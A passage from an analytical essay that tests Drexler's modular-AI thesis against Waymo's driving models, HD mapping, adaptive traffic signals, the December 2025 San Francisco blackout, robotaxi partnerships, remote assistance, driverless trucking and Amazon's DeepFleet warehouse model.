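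Waymo's broadest models run mostly in its data centres, where a slow answer does no harm. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a *world model*, which generates imaginary surroundings that respond to what the car does. It is built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can ask in words for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant in the road, and then see how the driving software performs. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes all the car's sensors.

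Waymo says most other companies train their simulators only on what their own cars have recorded. Such a simulator can't easily generate something those cars never recorded, such as an elephant. A general model can, but its elephant may move in a way no real animal would, and the driving software could then learn to avoid something that doesn't exist. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on whether its software drives the same way in simulation and on real roads. Waymo claims the highest realism yet on internal benchmarks, but outsiders can't compare the two simulators without a shared test.

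| System | General model it starts from | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's student driving models | Gemini, in part and through a teacher | In the car |
| Waymo's onboard checking program | None disclosed | In the car |
| Waymo's teacher models | Gemini, in part | Data centre, for training |
| Waymo's world model | Genie 3 | Data centre, for simulation |
| EMMA | Gemini | Research |
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Cosmos-Reason | Research and road tests in a car |

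A Waymo car therefore depends on several general models, although none of them runs in the car in its original form. The supply is more concentrated than it looks from the finished car, because Alphabet owns Gemini, Genie 3 and Waymo. A competitor without such a parent has to build its own general models or get them from a company like Nvidia.

### Does the fleet learn as Drexler expected?

Waymo's learning process closely resembles the one in Drexler's report. According to Waymo, an AI model called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. The developers generate better alternatives, train the driving software on them, and test the new version in simulation. If it passes their safety checks, they send it to the cars, which do not learn individually.

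The arithmetic about pooled experience applies here too, since Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles doing similar work in October 2026. A car can also learn from the traffic around it. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles of observing other road users improved their model as much as two or three miles of a Waymo safety driver's own driving. All their recordings came from Waymo's vehicles, however, so the ratio could be less favorable for data from other kinds of car.

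Driving doesn't improve in proportion to experience. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers trained a model to imitate human drivers and found that its gains flattened after about 20,000 scenes. If each scene lasted ten seconds, 4,000 cars could record that many in under a minute. The research model was small, and it probably needed more varied scenes or a different kind of training. Once a model has learned ordinary driving, a large fleet is useful mostly for the rare events its cars encounter, which is why Waymo needs a Critic to find them.

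Drexler's limit on repeated errors is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on how "promptly" engineers correct a fault. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 days of driving by one car, and engineers take 30 days to find it, correct it and test the correction. A fleet of 4,000 cars will meet the fault about 12 times before the new software arrives, and a fleet of 20,000 about 60 times. Each car's chance of meeting it is about 0.3% in both fleets, far above 1/N. Engineers would discover the fault sooner with a larger fleet, but testing the correction would take just as long.

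The kind of experience matters as well as the amount. Waymo was first to run a large driverless service, even though Tesla has sold millions of cars that can send driving data back to the company, which suggests that the number of vehicles is not decisive. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system is a "false summit", because a human who takes over hides what the software would have done next. Waymo has an interest in making this argument, and its use of lidar and detailed maps may explain as much of its lead. But software does learn less about recovering from its mistakes from a thousand miles in which a person corrected every one than from a thousand miles on its own.

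The training cost per vehicle falls as 1/N, where N is the number of vehicles, at least while they all use the same software. A $100 million training run costs $25,000 per car for a fleet of 4,000 and $5,000 per car for a fleet of 20,000. Other costs, such as sensors and onboard computers, grow with the fleet.

### Conversation and driving

Drexler's other claim has also held up, though not quite for his reasons. None of the developers described here uses one network for both talking and driving. Tesla, for instance, has offered the chatbot Grok in its cars since July 2025, but separate software steers them. A chatbot can take a second to produce a good reply, but driving software must respond faster, and the two tasks need models of different sizes.

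Drexler would probably have been more surprised by how much driving and conversation share in development. Gemini can hold a witty conversation, and Waymo used it to train the part of its system that makes sense of strange scenes. EMMA had lower error with Gemini's training, which is modest evidence for something Drexler had doubted, that a system can gain something from learning very different tasks together.

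Drexler ruled out only deep reinforcement learning on a single system. Gemini acquired most of its breadth by learning to predict text, images and other data, so it is not strictly a counterexample to his sentence. But the alternative he recommended looks less necessary. He wanted a separate component to learn about human behaviour in depth, so that a driving system could draw on it when a ball appeared. Waymo gets much of that knowledge from a model that learned it alongside unrelated subjects such as chemistry and cooking.

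### Where the cars can drive

Every driverless system has an *operational design domain*, which is the set of places, road types, weather, times of day and speeds it is meant to handle. Engineers call a system Level 2 if it steers and controls speed while a person supervises, and Level 4 if it drives itself within its domain. A Level 5 car, which nobody operates yet, would drive anywhere a person could.

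Several generous limits on where and when a driving system can operate can combine into a strict one. If a system can handle 90% of a region's roads, 90% of its weather and 90% of the hours in a week, and these conditions are independent, it is available for only about 73% of combinations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The system must also be allowed to drive the entire route, so one forbidden bridge can rule out an otherwise easy trip.

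*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, funded partly from $5 billion of new debt. Fleet size is a poor measure of generality, though this growth would be strong evidence of demand and of confidence in the software. Sixteen thousand more cars in Phoenix would drive many more miles without showing that the system could handle anywhere else.

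The number of different places where the software can drive is more informative about how general it is. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by January 2026 it had added the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Few human drivers would need training to move between these cities, but Waymo makes a detailed map of each one and tests its software there before it accepts passengers. The software can already drive when Waymo brings it to a new city, so most of the work is finding out what is different there, such as unusual junctions, local traffic rules or the way people cross the road.

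Developers can reuse most of what the software has learned when they move it to a new type of vehicle, but they have to adapt it to the new sensor readings and test it again. A van brakes differently from a small car, and if its sensors are higher up, every object appears from a different angle.

Weather also limits a system. Fog and heavy rain obscure a camera's view but affect radar much less. Snow hides lane markings and makes braking less predictable. Heavy snow is rare in all six of those early service areas, so success there is little evidence that the system could handle a winter in Minneapolis. The world model can create snowy streets for training, but Waymo would still need to confirm on real ones that the car behaves as it did in simulation.

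According to Waymo's figures, the system performs very well within these limits. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares more than 170 million driverless miles, up to December 2025, with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The driverless cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes across three categories of serious crash. Waymo made the comparison itself, and it applies only to the cities where the cars already operate.

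Tesla's supervised software works on most American roads, but a person has to watch and be ready to take over. When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it kept to a small part of the city and put an employee in the passenger seat. It began to offer some rides without one only in January 2026. Software from the same family can therefore have a much larger domain with a human supervisor than without one.

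The reason is that a driverless fleet has to be more reliable than a supervised car. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. A commuter who supervises it for 20 miles a day will see one about every seven weeks and may think the car almost drives itself. But if 4,000 driverless cars each cover 150 miles a day with the same software, they will make 600 dangerous mistakes a day, with nobody at the wheel to correct them.

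## Maps and traffic control

A driverless car depends on maps, which someone has to make and update, and on traffic signals, which usually belong to a city. Shah's argument about end-to-end training suggests that a good enough driving system would take over much of this work, because it could read any road for itself. The same company might even time the traffic lights. Drexler's theory suggests that driving, mapping and traffic control would be separate services that exchange information. So far, driving systems have started to do some of what maps do, while traffic signals have stayed separate for reasons that have little to do with AI.

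### What a detailed map contains

An ordinary navigation map records streets as lines, accurate to within a few metres. A *high-definition map*, or HD map, records the edges and centre line of each lane to within about ten centimetres, along with kerbs, crossings, stop lines and signs. It also records which lanes connect at a junction and which traffic light applies to which lane.

To build a map for self-driving cars, a company drives cars with lidar, cameras and satellite positioning along every street, often several times. Software aligns the recordings, removes the traffic and labels the fixed features, and people check the labels. Roads change, so the cars that later use the map also report where their sensor readings differ from it. After confirming a change, the company sends the updated map to the whole fleet.

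The car uses the map partly to find its own position. Among tall buildings, satellite positioning can be wrong by five metres, which is more than the width of a lane. By matching the kerbs and poles around it to those on the map, the car can reduce the error to centimetres. The map also shows things the sensors can't detect, such as a stop line hidden behind a lorry. But it doesn't show current traffic, and it can be out of date. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into driving simulations, includes road works where temporary lanes and detours contradict the map.

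### Three ways to get one

Waymo usually maps a city first, and it plans to do the same in Munich, where it announced plans for a robotaxi service in August 2026. Waymo's *Servus München* lists high-definition mapping as the first step. According to Reuters' *Waymo to begin testing autonomous vehicles in Munich* (2026), staff will drive the cars manually to map the streets, then sit behind the wheel during tests, and the company hopes to open the service towards the end of 2027. Mapping can disturb residents, and Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) mentions complaints from Londoners about the noise of Waymo's cars shunting back and forth.

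Mobileye builds its maps from data sent by its customers' cars. The cars already have cameras for driver assistance, and their software sends Mobileye short descriptions of lanes and signs instead of video. The descriptions take up about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, so a car that drives 15,000 kilometres a year sends only about 150 megabytes. Mobileye combines many cars' descriptions into one map, which stays most current where traffic is heaviest.

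Tesla and Wayve use an ordinary navigation map to choose the route, but their software works out the road layout as the car drives. Several Chinese carmakers have also dropped HD maps from their driver-assistance systems, partly because keeping detailed maps of so many cities up to date was expensive. End-to-end training alone doesn't remove the need for an HD map. *AutoE2E* (2026) presents an end-to-end driving system that still requires one, and lists replacing it with a navigation map as future work.

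A map made on the move can help the software plan. In *MAP* (2025), a planner that used one had an average path error of 2.48 metres, compared with 3.46 metres for an earlier system. The new planner also differed in other ways, so the map may not explain the whole improvement.

### Driving with and without a map

A cleaner experiment changes only the information a planner receives. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) removed the camera images from an end-to-end planner and gave it either an HD map or stored impressions of earlier drives through the same place. In every version, the planner still received the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The table gives scores out of 100 on three simulated tests.

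| Information about the surroundings | NAVSIMv1 | NAVSIMv2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Memory of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| HD map | 86.6 | 40.8 | – |
| None | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIMv1, the map closed about two-thirds of the gap between driving with no view of the road and driving with cameras. But NAVSIMv1 is a weak test of driving by map alone, because the planner had to choose a path for only four seconds, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake. Bench2Drive has longer routes that start from a standstill and depend more on other traffic, and there the planner did far worse with the map alone than with cameras.

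In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) tested what a map adds to a planner that already has cameras. On NAVSIMv2, their planner scored 44.9 without a map and 46.4 or 47.1 with an HD map, depending on the map's format. It scored 48.6 with stored street-level photographs of the road ahead. The photographs helped it stay in its lane and make progress, but its collision scores fell slightly, perhaps because it drove less cautiously even though the photographs gave it no more information about the other cars.

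These average gains are modest, but stored information can matter much more in some cases. When Yeon and colleagues covered the simulated cameras with heavy mud, the planner scored 32.8 with the photographs and 21.0 without them. A driverless fleet will eventually encounter mud, snow and hidden stop signs, so a map may be worth its cost even if it rarely changes what the car does.

Camera-based planning also seems to work on unfamiliar streets. Löwens and colleagues trained the camera-based planner without any recordings from Pittsburgh, and its score there didn't fall. But a planner trained with a map may come to rely on it. *D2HDMap* (2026) studied software that draws the road layout during the drive, and found that models trained with an HD map drew the road much less accurately without one. The models had probably learned to copy the map instead of detecting the road.

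Together, the tests suggest that better software partly absorbs the HD map's role, making the map a backup instead of a requirement. *PriorEye* replaced one outside source with another, since its photographs came from Google Street View and the system needed a map of lane centres to find the right ones.

### Who makes maps, and who may

Google surveys streets for its own maps. The Dutch company TomTom and HERE, which a group of German carmakers bought from Nokia in 2015, sell maps to the car industry. In 2022 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom founded the Overture Maps Foundation to publish free map data they could all build on. Large firms that compete in AI have chosen to share a basic map, which suggests they see little advantage in each making one.

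National law can keep mapping separate from driving even when a driving company wants to make its own maps. China allows only licensed domestic firms to survey roads for navigation maps. In 2022 its Ministry of Natural Resources clarified that the surveying rules also cover cars that collect and process the positions of things around them. A foreign carmaker must therefore work with a licensed company such as Baidu or NavInfo. The rules can apply even to a car that uses no HD map, because such a car also needs sensor data to improve its software. Since 2021, India has allowed only Indian companies to make the most detailed maps of the country, though foreign firms may license them.

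### How a signal chooses its timings

Many traffic signals follow a fixed plan that engineers calculated from past traffic counts. *DGLight* (2026) names Webster's formula as the classic method:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the length in seconds of a full cycle of the lights, and L is the time lost in each cycle while the lights change. To find Y, engineers divide the traffic on the busiest approach in each phase by the most that approach could carry, then add the results. Suppose the main road is at 0.5 of its capacity, the side street is at 0.1, and L is 10 seconds. The best cycle is then 20/0.4 = 50 seconds, with the 40 seconds of green split five to one. If traffic on the main road grows to 0.7, the best cycle doubles to 100 seconds, so a plan from several years ago can be badly wrong.

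An adaptive system adjusts the timings as traffic changes. A British government laboratory developed one such system, SCOOT, with industry around 1980. Detectors in the road count vehicles some distance before the junction, and a central computer predicts when they will reach the queue. Shortly before each change of lights, the computer compares the likely delay if the change comes a few seconds earlier, on time or a few seconds later. It makes similar small adjustments to the cycle length and to the *offset*, the interval between lights turning green at neighbouring junctions. In the laboratory's own journey-time surveys, SCOOT reduced delay by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans.

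Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, uses a local computer at each junction instead of a central one. The computer groups approaching vehicles into clusters and schedules them like jobs on a machine. Suppose six cars need 12 seconds to cross, two cars on the other road need 4, and the lights take 5 seconds to change. If the six go first, the other two wait 17 seconds each, a total of 34. If the two go first, the six wait 9 seconds each, a total of 54, so the computer lets the larger group go first. It then sends its expected departures to the neighbouring junctions, which use them in their own schedules.

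The university's team tested Surtrac at nine Pittsburgh junctions in 2012 by driving set routes before and after the junctions switched to it. Travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40%. These gains also depend on how good the old timings were, so Surtrac may not be much better than SCOOT. Still, the pilot shows that separate controllers with very narrow abilities can coordinate well if they exchange the right numbers.

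Google's Green Light recommends signal changes to city engineers instead of controlling the lights itself. It uses driving data from Google Maps to work out how a junction's signals behave and where drivers stop unnecessarily, then suggests a change, such as a different offset. The engineers decide whether to make the change, which they can do with their existing equipment. In 2023, when Green Light covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, Google reported up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are best cases, and Google estimated the emissions from traffic patterns. Developers also measured the effects of SCOOT and Surtrac, so none of these figures is independent.

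### Language models as signal controllers

Researchers have recently tried using general language models to control traffic signals. The model receives a text description of the queues and chooses which direction gets the next green light. *OracleTSC* (2026) compared several controllers at one simulated junction.

| Controller | Average travel time (seconds) | Vehicles in the queue |
|---|---|---|
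| Fixed plans | 552–924 | – |
| Llama 3, without extra training | 594.9 | 138.6 |
| Llama 3, trained for signals | 146.9 | 45.5 |
| Specialist reinforcement learning | about 100–120 | about 23–28 |

Without extra training, the language model did no better than some of the fixed plans. Training brought it much closer to the specialists, but its queue was still well over 50% longer than theirs. *DGLight* trained a language model for the same job, using a separate critic to guide its choices. In both cases, developers made a general model useful by training it specifically for this job.

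Llama 3 is an old model, and the version in these tests had only 8 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better. But it isn't clear what a general model's breadth would add, because the controller chooses among a few options using a short list of numbers, and most of a language model's knowledge is irrelevant to that. *OracleTSC* emphasises that the language model gives a reason for each decision. This could help engineers, although the stated reason may not be what produced the decision. A language model might be more useful supervising the signal controllers, for example by reading notices of road works and football matches and warning the controllers about them.

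### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Fortune (2025) described videos of other Waymo cars that stopped with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of a junction.

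The cause was a precaution in the software, which at some dark signals asks Waymo's remote staff to confirm that the car may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers began to arrive late. Waiting cars blocked junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or recalling them to their depots.

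Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them. In more than 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

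*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments, describes the effects on the city. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation, and one held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

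The signals and the driving software each failed in familiar ways, but the trouble came from how they and the staff supporting the cars depended on each other. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute. If the reasons are unrelated, staff receive about 8 requests a minute and almost never more than 20. A power cut can make many cars need help at the same time, for the same reason. If the chance rises to 10%, about 80 requests arrive in the first minute, and a team that can answer 20 falls 60 behind. Human drivers also slow down at dark signals, but they don't depend on a shared support team to proceed.

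A dark traffic light also doesn't show whether one bulb or a whole district has lost power. Waymo has since created a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars have this context and send fewer requests. It has also set up alerts for sudden increases in requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described extra training for its hotline staff, but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

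These changes connect systems that remain separate. A more capable driving model might have needed fewer confirmations, but it would still have benefited from knowing how far the blackout extended. Some connections can fail in the same emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and a car that can't reach the company can't receive confirmations or blackout warnings.

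### Why signals stay separate

San Francisco operates its signals and emergency services, but it doesn't license the cars that depend on them. California's motor vehicle department approves driverless cars for the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves their passenger service. The city has therefore had to ask these state bodies to require emergency plans, joint exercises and data on stalled cars. CPUC's next step, the proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers permits, exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles but leaves those requests unresolved. A company that wanted to run the cars and the signals as one system would need agreement from all three authorities, and then from their counterparts in any other city it entered.

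Public ownership also affects whom the signals serve. A city has to consider pedestrians, buses and ambulances as well as cars, while a robotaxi company that timed the lights would be tempted to favour its own passengers. Adaptive control can spread without private ownership. The government of New South Wales developed SCATS, a rival to SCOOT, and cities in many countries now use it.

Equipment also lasts a long time. If a city has 1,000 junctions and replaces each controller after 20 years, it renews only 50 a year, so a method that needs new controllers would take a decade to reach half of them. Green Light avoids this delay by working with existing equipment. It also leaves the decision, and probably much of the liability, with the city's engineers. Modern signal cabinets usually contain a simple, separate device that makes the lights flash if two conflicting directions get a green at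 the same time, and a city would be unwise to give that job to a large learned model.

The limits of AI explain less, though they do explain why a city wouldn't put a general language model in charge of a junction today, since specialists are better and cheaper. But Surtrac worked in 2012, and many cities still use fixed plans. By contrast, driving companies can usually replace maps without a city's permission, and several have started to. Alphabet owns Waymo, Google Maps and Green Light, so it has most of what it would need to coordinate cars with signals, but it lacks the authority to change the lights.

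## Fleet operation, freight and warehouses

Apart from traffic lights, which the city controls, a robotaxi company can mostly choose who does the work around its cars. It can run the app and clean the seats itself, or pay other firms to do so. Several companies changed these arrangements in 2026, and their choices help show whether the work stays divided because the jobs differ or because the firms are separate.

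### One trip

Suppose a passenger in Phoenix books a ride home in Waymo's app. The app is ordinary software. A pricing program calculates the fare from the distance, likely travel time and current demand, under rules that Waymo's staff set.

Another program chooses which car to send. Sending each passenger the nearest free car can waste time. Suppose car A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while car B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. The two passengers wait 11 minutes in total if the first gets car A, but seven if the first gets car B. The Hungarian method, published in 1955, finds the assignment with the lowest total wait for any number of cars and passengers, without learning from data. Waymo doesn't publish its matching program, but ride-hailing companies commonly combine this kind of optimisation with learned forecasts of travel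 time and demand.

Waymo's AI then drives the car. If it can't interpret a scene, it may ask remote staff for advice. After the passenger gets out, software decides whether the car should wait, move to an area where it expects more requests, or return to a depot. At the depot, people clean the car, plug it in and repair any damage. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts its fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars. An average car therefore makes at least 16 trips a day and needs this depot work often.

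| Job | What does the work | Waymo's own service | Austin and Atlanta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Ordinary software | Waymo | Uber |
| Matching car to rider | Optimisation software, with learned forecasts | Waymo | Uber |
| Pricing | Ordinary software, under rules from staff | Waymo | Uber |
| Positioning idle cars | Optimisation software, with learned forecasts | Waymo | Uber, at least in part |
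| Driving | AI | Waymo | Waymo |
| Remote assistance | People | Waymo | Waymo |
| Cleaning and repair | People | Waymo and contractors | Uber and a contractor |
| Charging | People, with scheduling software | Waymo and contractors | Uber and a contractor |

### Partners who become rivals

From 2023 Uber also offered some Waymo cars in Phoenix. In June 2026 Washenko (2026) reported in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* that the arrangement had ended. *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, carried statements from both companies confirming this. Uber called it "an intentionally limited deployment" of just over a dozen vehicles, and Waymo said the cars had already rejoined its own fleet. According to Kenney (2026), in *Uber And Waymo Broke Up In This Major US City*, the contract had simply expired. The end of such a small pilot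 is weak evidence that partnerships fail, especially as Uber was already preparing to work with another robotaxi developer in Phoenix.

The change in Austin and Atlanta is more important, because Uber has hundreds of Waymo cars there and passengers can book them only through Uber. Waymo will offer them through its own app from January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* describes this as Waymo's exit from the partnership, but Uber expects to keep Waymo cars on its app until at least May 2028, when the contract expires (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028*).

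Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said a practical reason for the change was that passengers who ask for a driverless car on Uber may get a human driver if no Waymo is close enough. Uber says it offered to add a separate robotaxi option, but Waymo reportedly declined. Mawakana also said that in the early days "we would partner because we didn't have the scale".

A simple formula shows why scale matters. If λ idle cars per square kilometre stand at random places, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is

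d = 1 / (2√λ)

With one car per square kilometre, d is 500 metres, and with four it is 250 metres. A company with few cars therefore gains a lot from a partner whose human drivers can fill the gaps, but gains less as its fleet grows. If two apps each control two of the four cars, d rises to about 354 metres. Passengers would wait longer than if both apps could offer every car, so the integrated service isn't necessarily more efficient.

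The companies also had trouble coordinating their work. According to press reports that Infobae summarises, Waymo complained about how Uber cleaned and routed the cars, while Uber objected to cars suddenly going out of service in bad weather and called the financial terms unsustainable. In May 2026 dozens of empty Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing technology. Each car may have driven competently, even though too many went to the same street. This is a plausible example of services that work well separately but produce a bad result together, though neither company has published enough to confirm it.

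Waymo still relies on other firms for work it could do itself. Moove, a fleet-management company, runs depots for it in Phoenix and Miami, and the car rental company Avis has a similar role in Dallas. In Nashville, passengers can book through either Waymo or Lyft, whose subsidiary Flexdrive looks after the cars. Waymo also buys its vehicles from carmakers. Tesla comes closer to doing everything itself, because it makes the car, the driving system and the app.

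Uber has instead divided the work further. In July 2025 it announced plans for at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years. Lucid will build the cars, Nuro will provide the driving system, and Uber or its fleet partners will own and operate them. Uber will own more cars than before, but it has also made agreements with Wayve, Waabi and Rivian, so it avoids depending on one supplier of driving software. According to InsideEVs, Uber aims to have 2,000 robotaxis on its app by the end of 2027, a tenth of what Waymo plans for its own fleet.

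Integration is also expensive. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Few companies could afford losses that large while building an app, a fleet and a driving system together, so some partnerships may exist only because one partner can't afford to do the other's job.

### Staff at a distance

Companies disclose little about the remote assistance in their driverless services. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles with questions about it. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

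All seven companies replied, but none would disclose how often staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). That rate largely determines how much human work the service needs. One person working without a pause could support 600 cars if each needs a minute of help every ten hours, but only 60 if each needs a minute every hour.

Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. At most of the companies, remote staff advise the car and don't steer it. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The average one-way delay between a Waymo car and its staff is 150 milliseconds within the US and 250 overseas. A car at 30 mph travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250. The delay would matter a great deal if the staff were steering,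 but much less if they were advising a stopped car. Markey's office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

All the companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey, who wants federal rules, interprets the companies' replies harshly, but the delays and staffing figures come from the companies themselves. The school bus case is harder to dismiss because the error came from the person who was supposed to catch the car's mistakes.

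### Driverless trucks

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving systems for heavy trucks, began carrying freight without a human driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Its customers are carriers, which have their own trucks, drivers and contracts with the firms whose goods they move. They plan this work in a *transportation management system*, software that records each load, assigns a truck and driver, and produces the bill.

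Aurora has worked with McLeod Software, which sells such a system, to let dispatchers book a driverless truck in the program they already use. The carrier's system sends the load's weight, pickup location and delivery time. Aurora's system checks whether the truck can handle the route and the forecast weather, then accepts or refuses the load. During the trip it sends back the truck's position and expected arrival time. The dispatcher can book and track the truck knowing almost nothing about how it drives, and without telling Aurora what the carrier charges.

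People still do much of the physical work. In the most common plan for driverless freight, a human driver brings the trailer from the customer to a terminal near the motorway. Staff there inspect the tyres, brakes and lights and attach the trailer to the driverless truck. At the other end, another driver takes the trailer to its destination. People also deal with breakdowns. American rules have long required the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles, so Aurora asked regulators to accept flashing lights on the cab instead.

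Each handover takes time, which is easier to justify on a long trip than a short one. Suppose a truck averages 65 mph and each of two handovers adds an hour and a half. A 1,000-mile trip takes 15.4 hours of driving, or 18.4 with the handovers. American law limits a human driver to 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour rest, so one person would need at least 25.4 hours. On a 240-mile trip, the driverless truck takes 6.7 hours and a human driver takes 3.7. Hanson's critics debated the cost of links in software. In trucking, that cost consists of yards, staff and waiting trailers. A driving system that could handle city streets and loading docks would remove some of that cost.

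### DeepFleet

A warehouse owner can avoid many of these contracts because it controls the floor, the robots and the orders. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. It also said that DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements, would reduce their travel time by 10%.

*DeepFleet* (2025) describes four competing designs that Amazon's researchers trained on the movements of robots at many Amazon sites, including floors where robots carry shelves and others where they sort packages. Each design's basic task is to predict what the robots will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers tested the designs on seven floors left out of training, with forecasts up to a minute ahead.

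| Design | What the model uses | Parameters | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked places | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot and the entire floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a series of pictures | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

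The robot-centric model did best on most measures. For each robot, it takes as input the 30 nearest robots and 100 nearby points on the floor, then predicts an action such as moving forward, turning or waiting. A simple program checks these actions one by one and makes a robot wait if another has already reserved its path. The models had different amounts of training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of design, but they suggest that a fleet model can learn a lot from local interactions without giving every robot a view of the whole floor.

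DeepFleet covers many sites but a narrow range of tasks. It can apply what it learns from a traffic jam in one building to another, but it can't answer a customer's email. The tests measured prediction, and the researchers said they "eventually hope" to use it for more than simulation. Amazon's claim of a 10% cut in travel time is about controlling robots, and the company didn't explain how it got that figure. Even if the figure is right, a robot that spends half of each job travelling would finish only 5% sooner.

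Using one model for all sites has not removed the need for local adjustment either. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), also by researchers at Amazon Robotics, warns that the best settings for one floor may not suit another and can change with demand and congestion. Its method repeatedly makes small changes to a setting, checks whether more work gets done, and moves the setting in the better direction.

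### Classical routing software

Delivery companies usually plan their routes with software based on the *vehicle routing problem*, which George Dantzig and John Ramser introduced in 1959. The task is to divide customers among vehicles and order each vehicle's stops so that the total cost is as low as possible. Real problems add limits such as delivery times and drivers' hours. Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 (10!) different orders, and twenty in more than two billion billion.

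Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, describe exact methods as one of the two main classical approaches to vehicle routing. These methods split the problem into cases and discard any case that can't beat the best plan found so far. They also add rules that every valid plan must obey. For example, if a group of customers needs q parcels and a van holds Q, at least q/Q vans, rounded up, must serve the group. Exact methods can prove that a plan is the best possible, but they usually become too slow as the problem grows.

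Heuristic methods look for a good plan quickly, without that proof. In *large neighbourhood search*, the program removes some customers from a complete plan, puts them back in a better arrangement, and repeats this thousands of times. In *hybrid genetic search*, it combines parts of good plans and then improves the result. Neither method has to learn from past deliveries, so routing software can start work for a new client with only a list of addresses, demands and travel times. DeepFleet learns how robots obstruct each other in buildings that Amazon knows in great detail. DeepFleet and routing software solve different problems, so a warehouse company could reasonably use both.

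### General models and routing

In February 2026 Tso, Schmittou and colleagues published *ConstraintBench*, which tested whether six general models could write complete plans without optimisation software. A separate program checked whether each plan obeyed every rule and compared it with the proven optimum. On 20 vehicle-routing problems, GPT-5.2 produced a valid plan 80% of the time, while three models did so only 10% of the time. The average was 41.7%, and no model produced a plan within 0.1% of the optimum.

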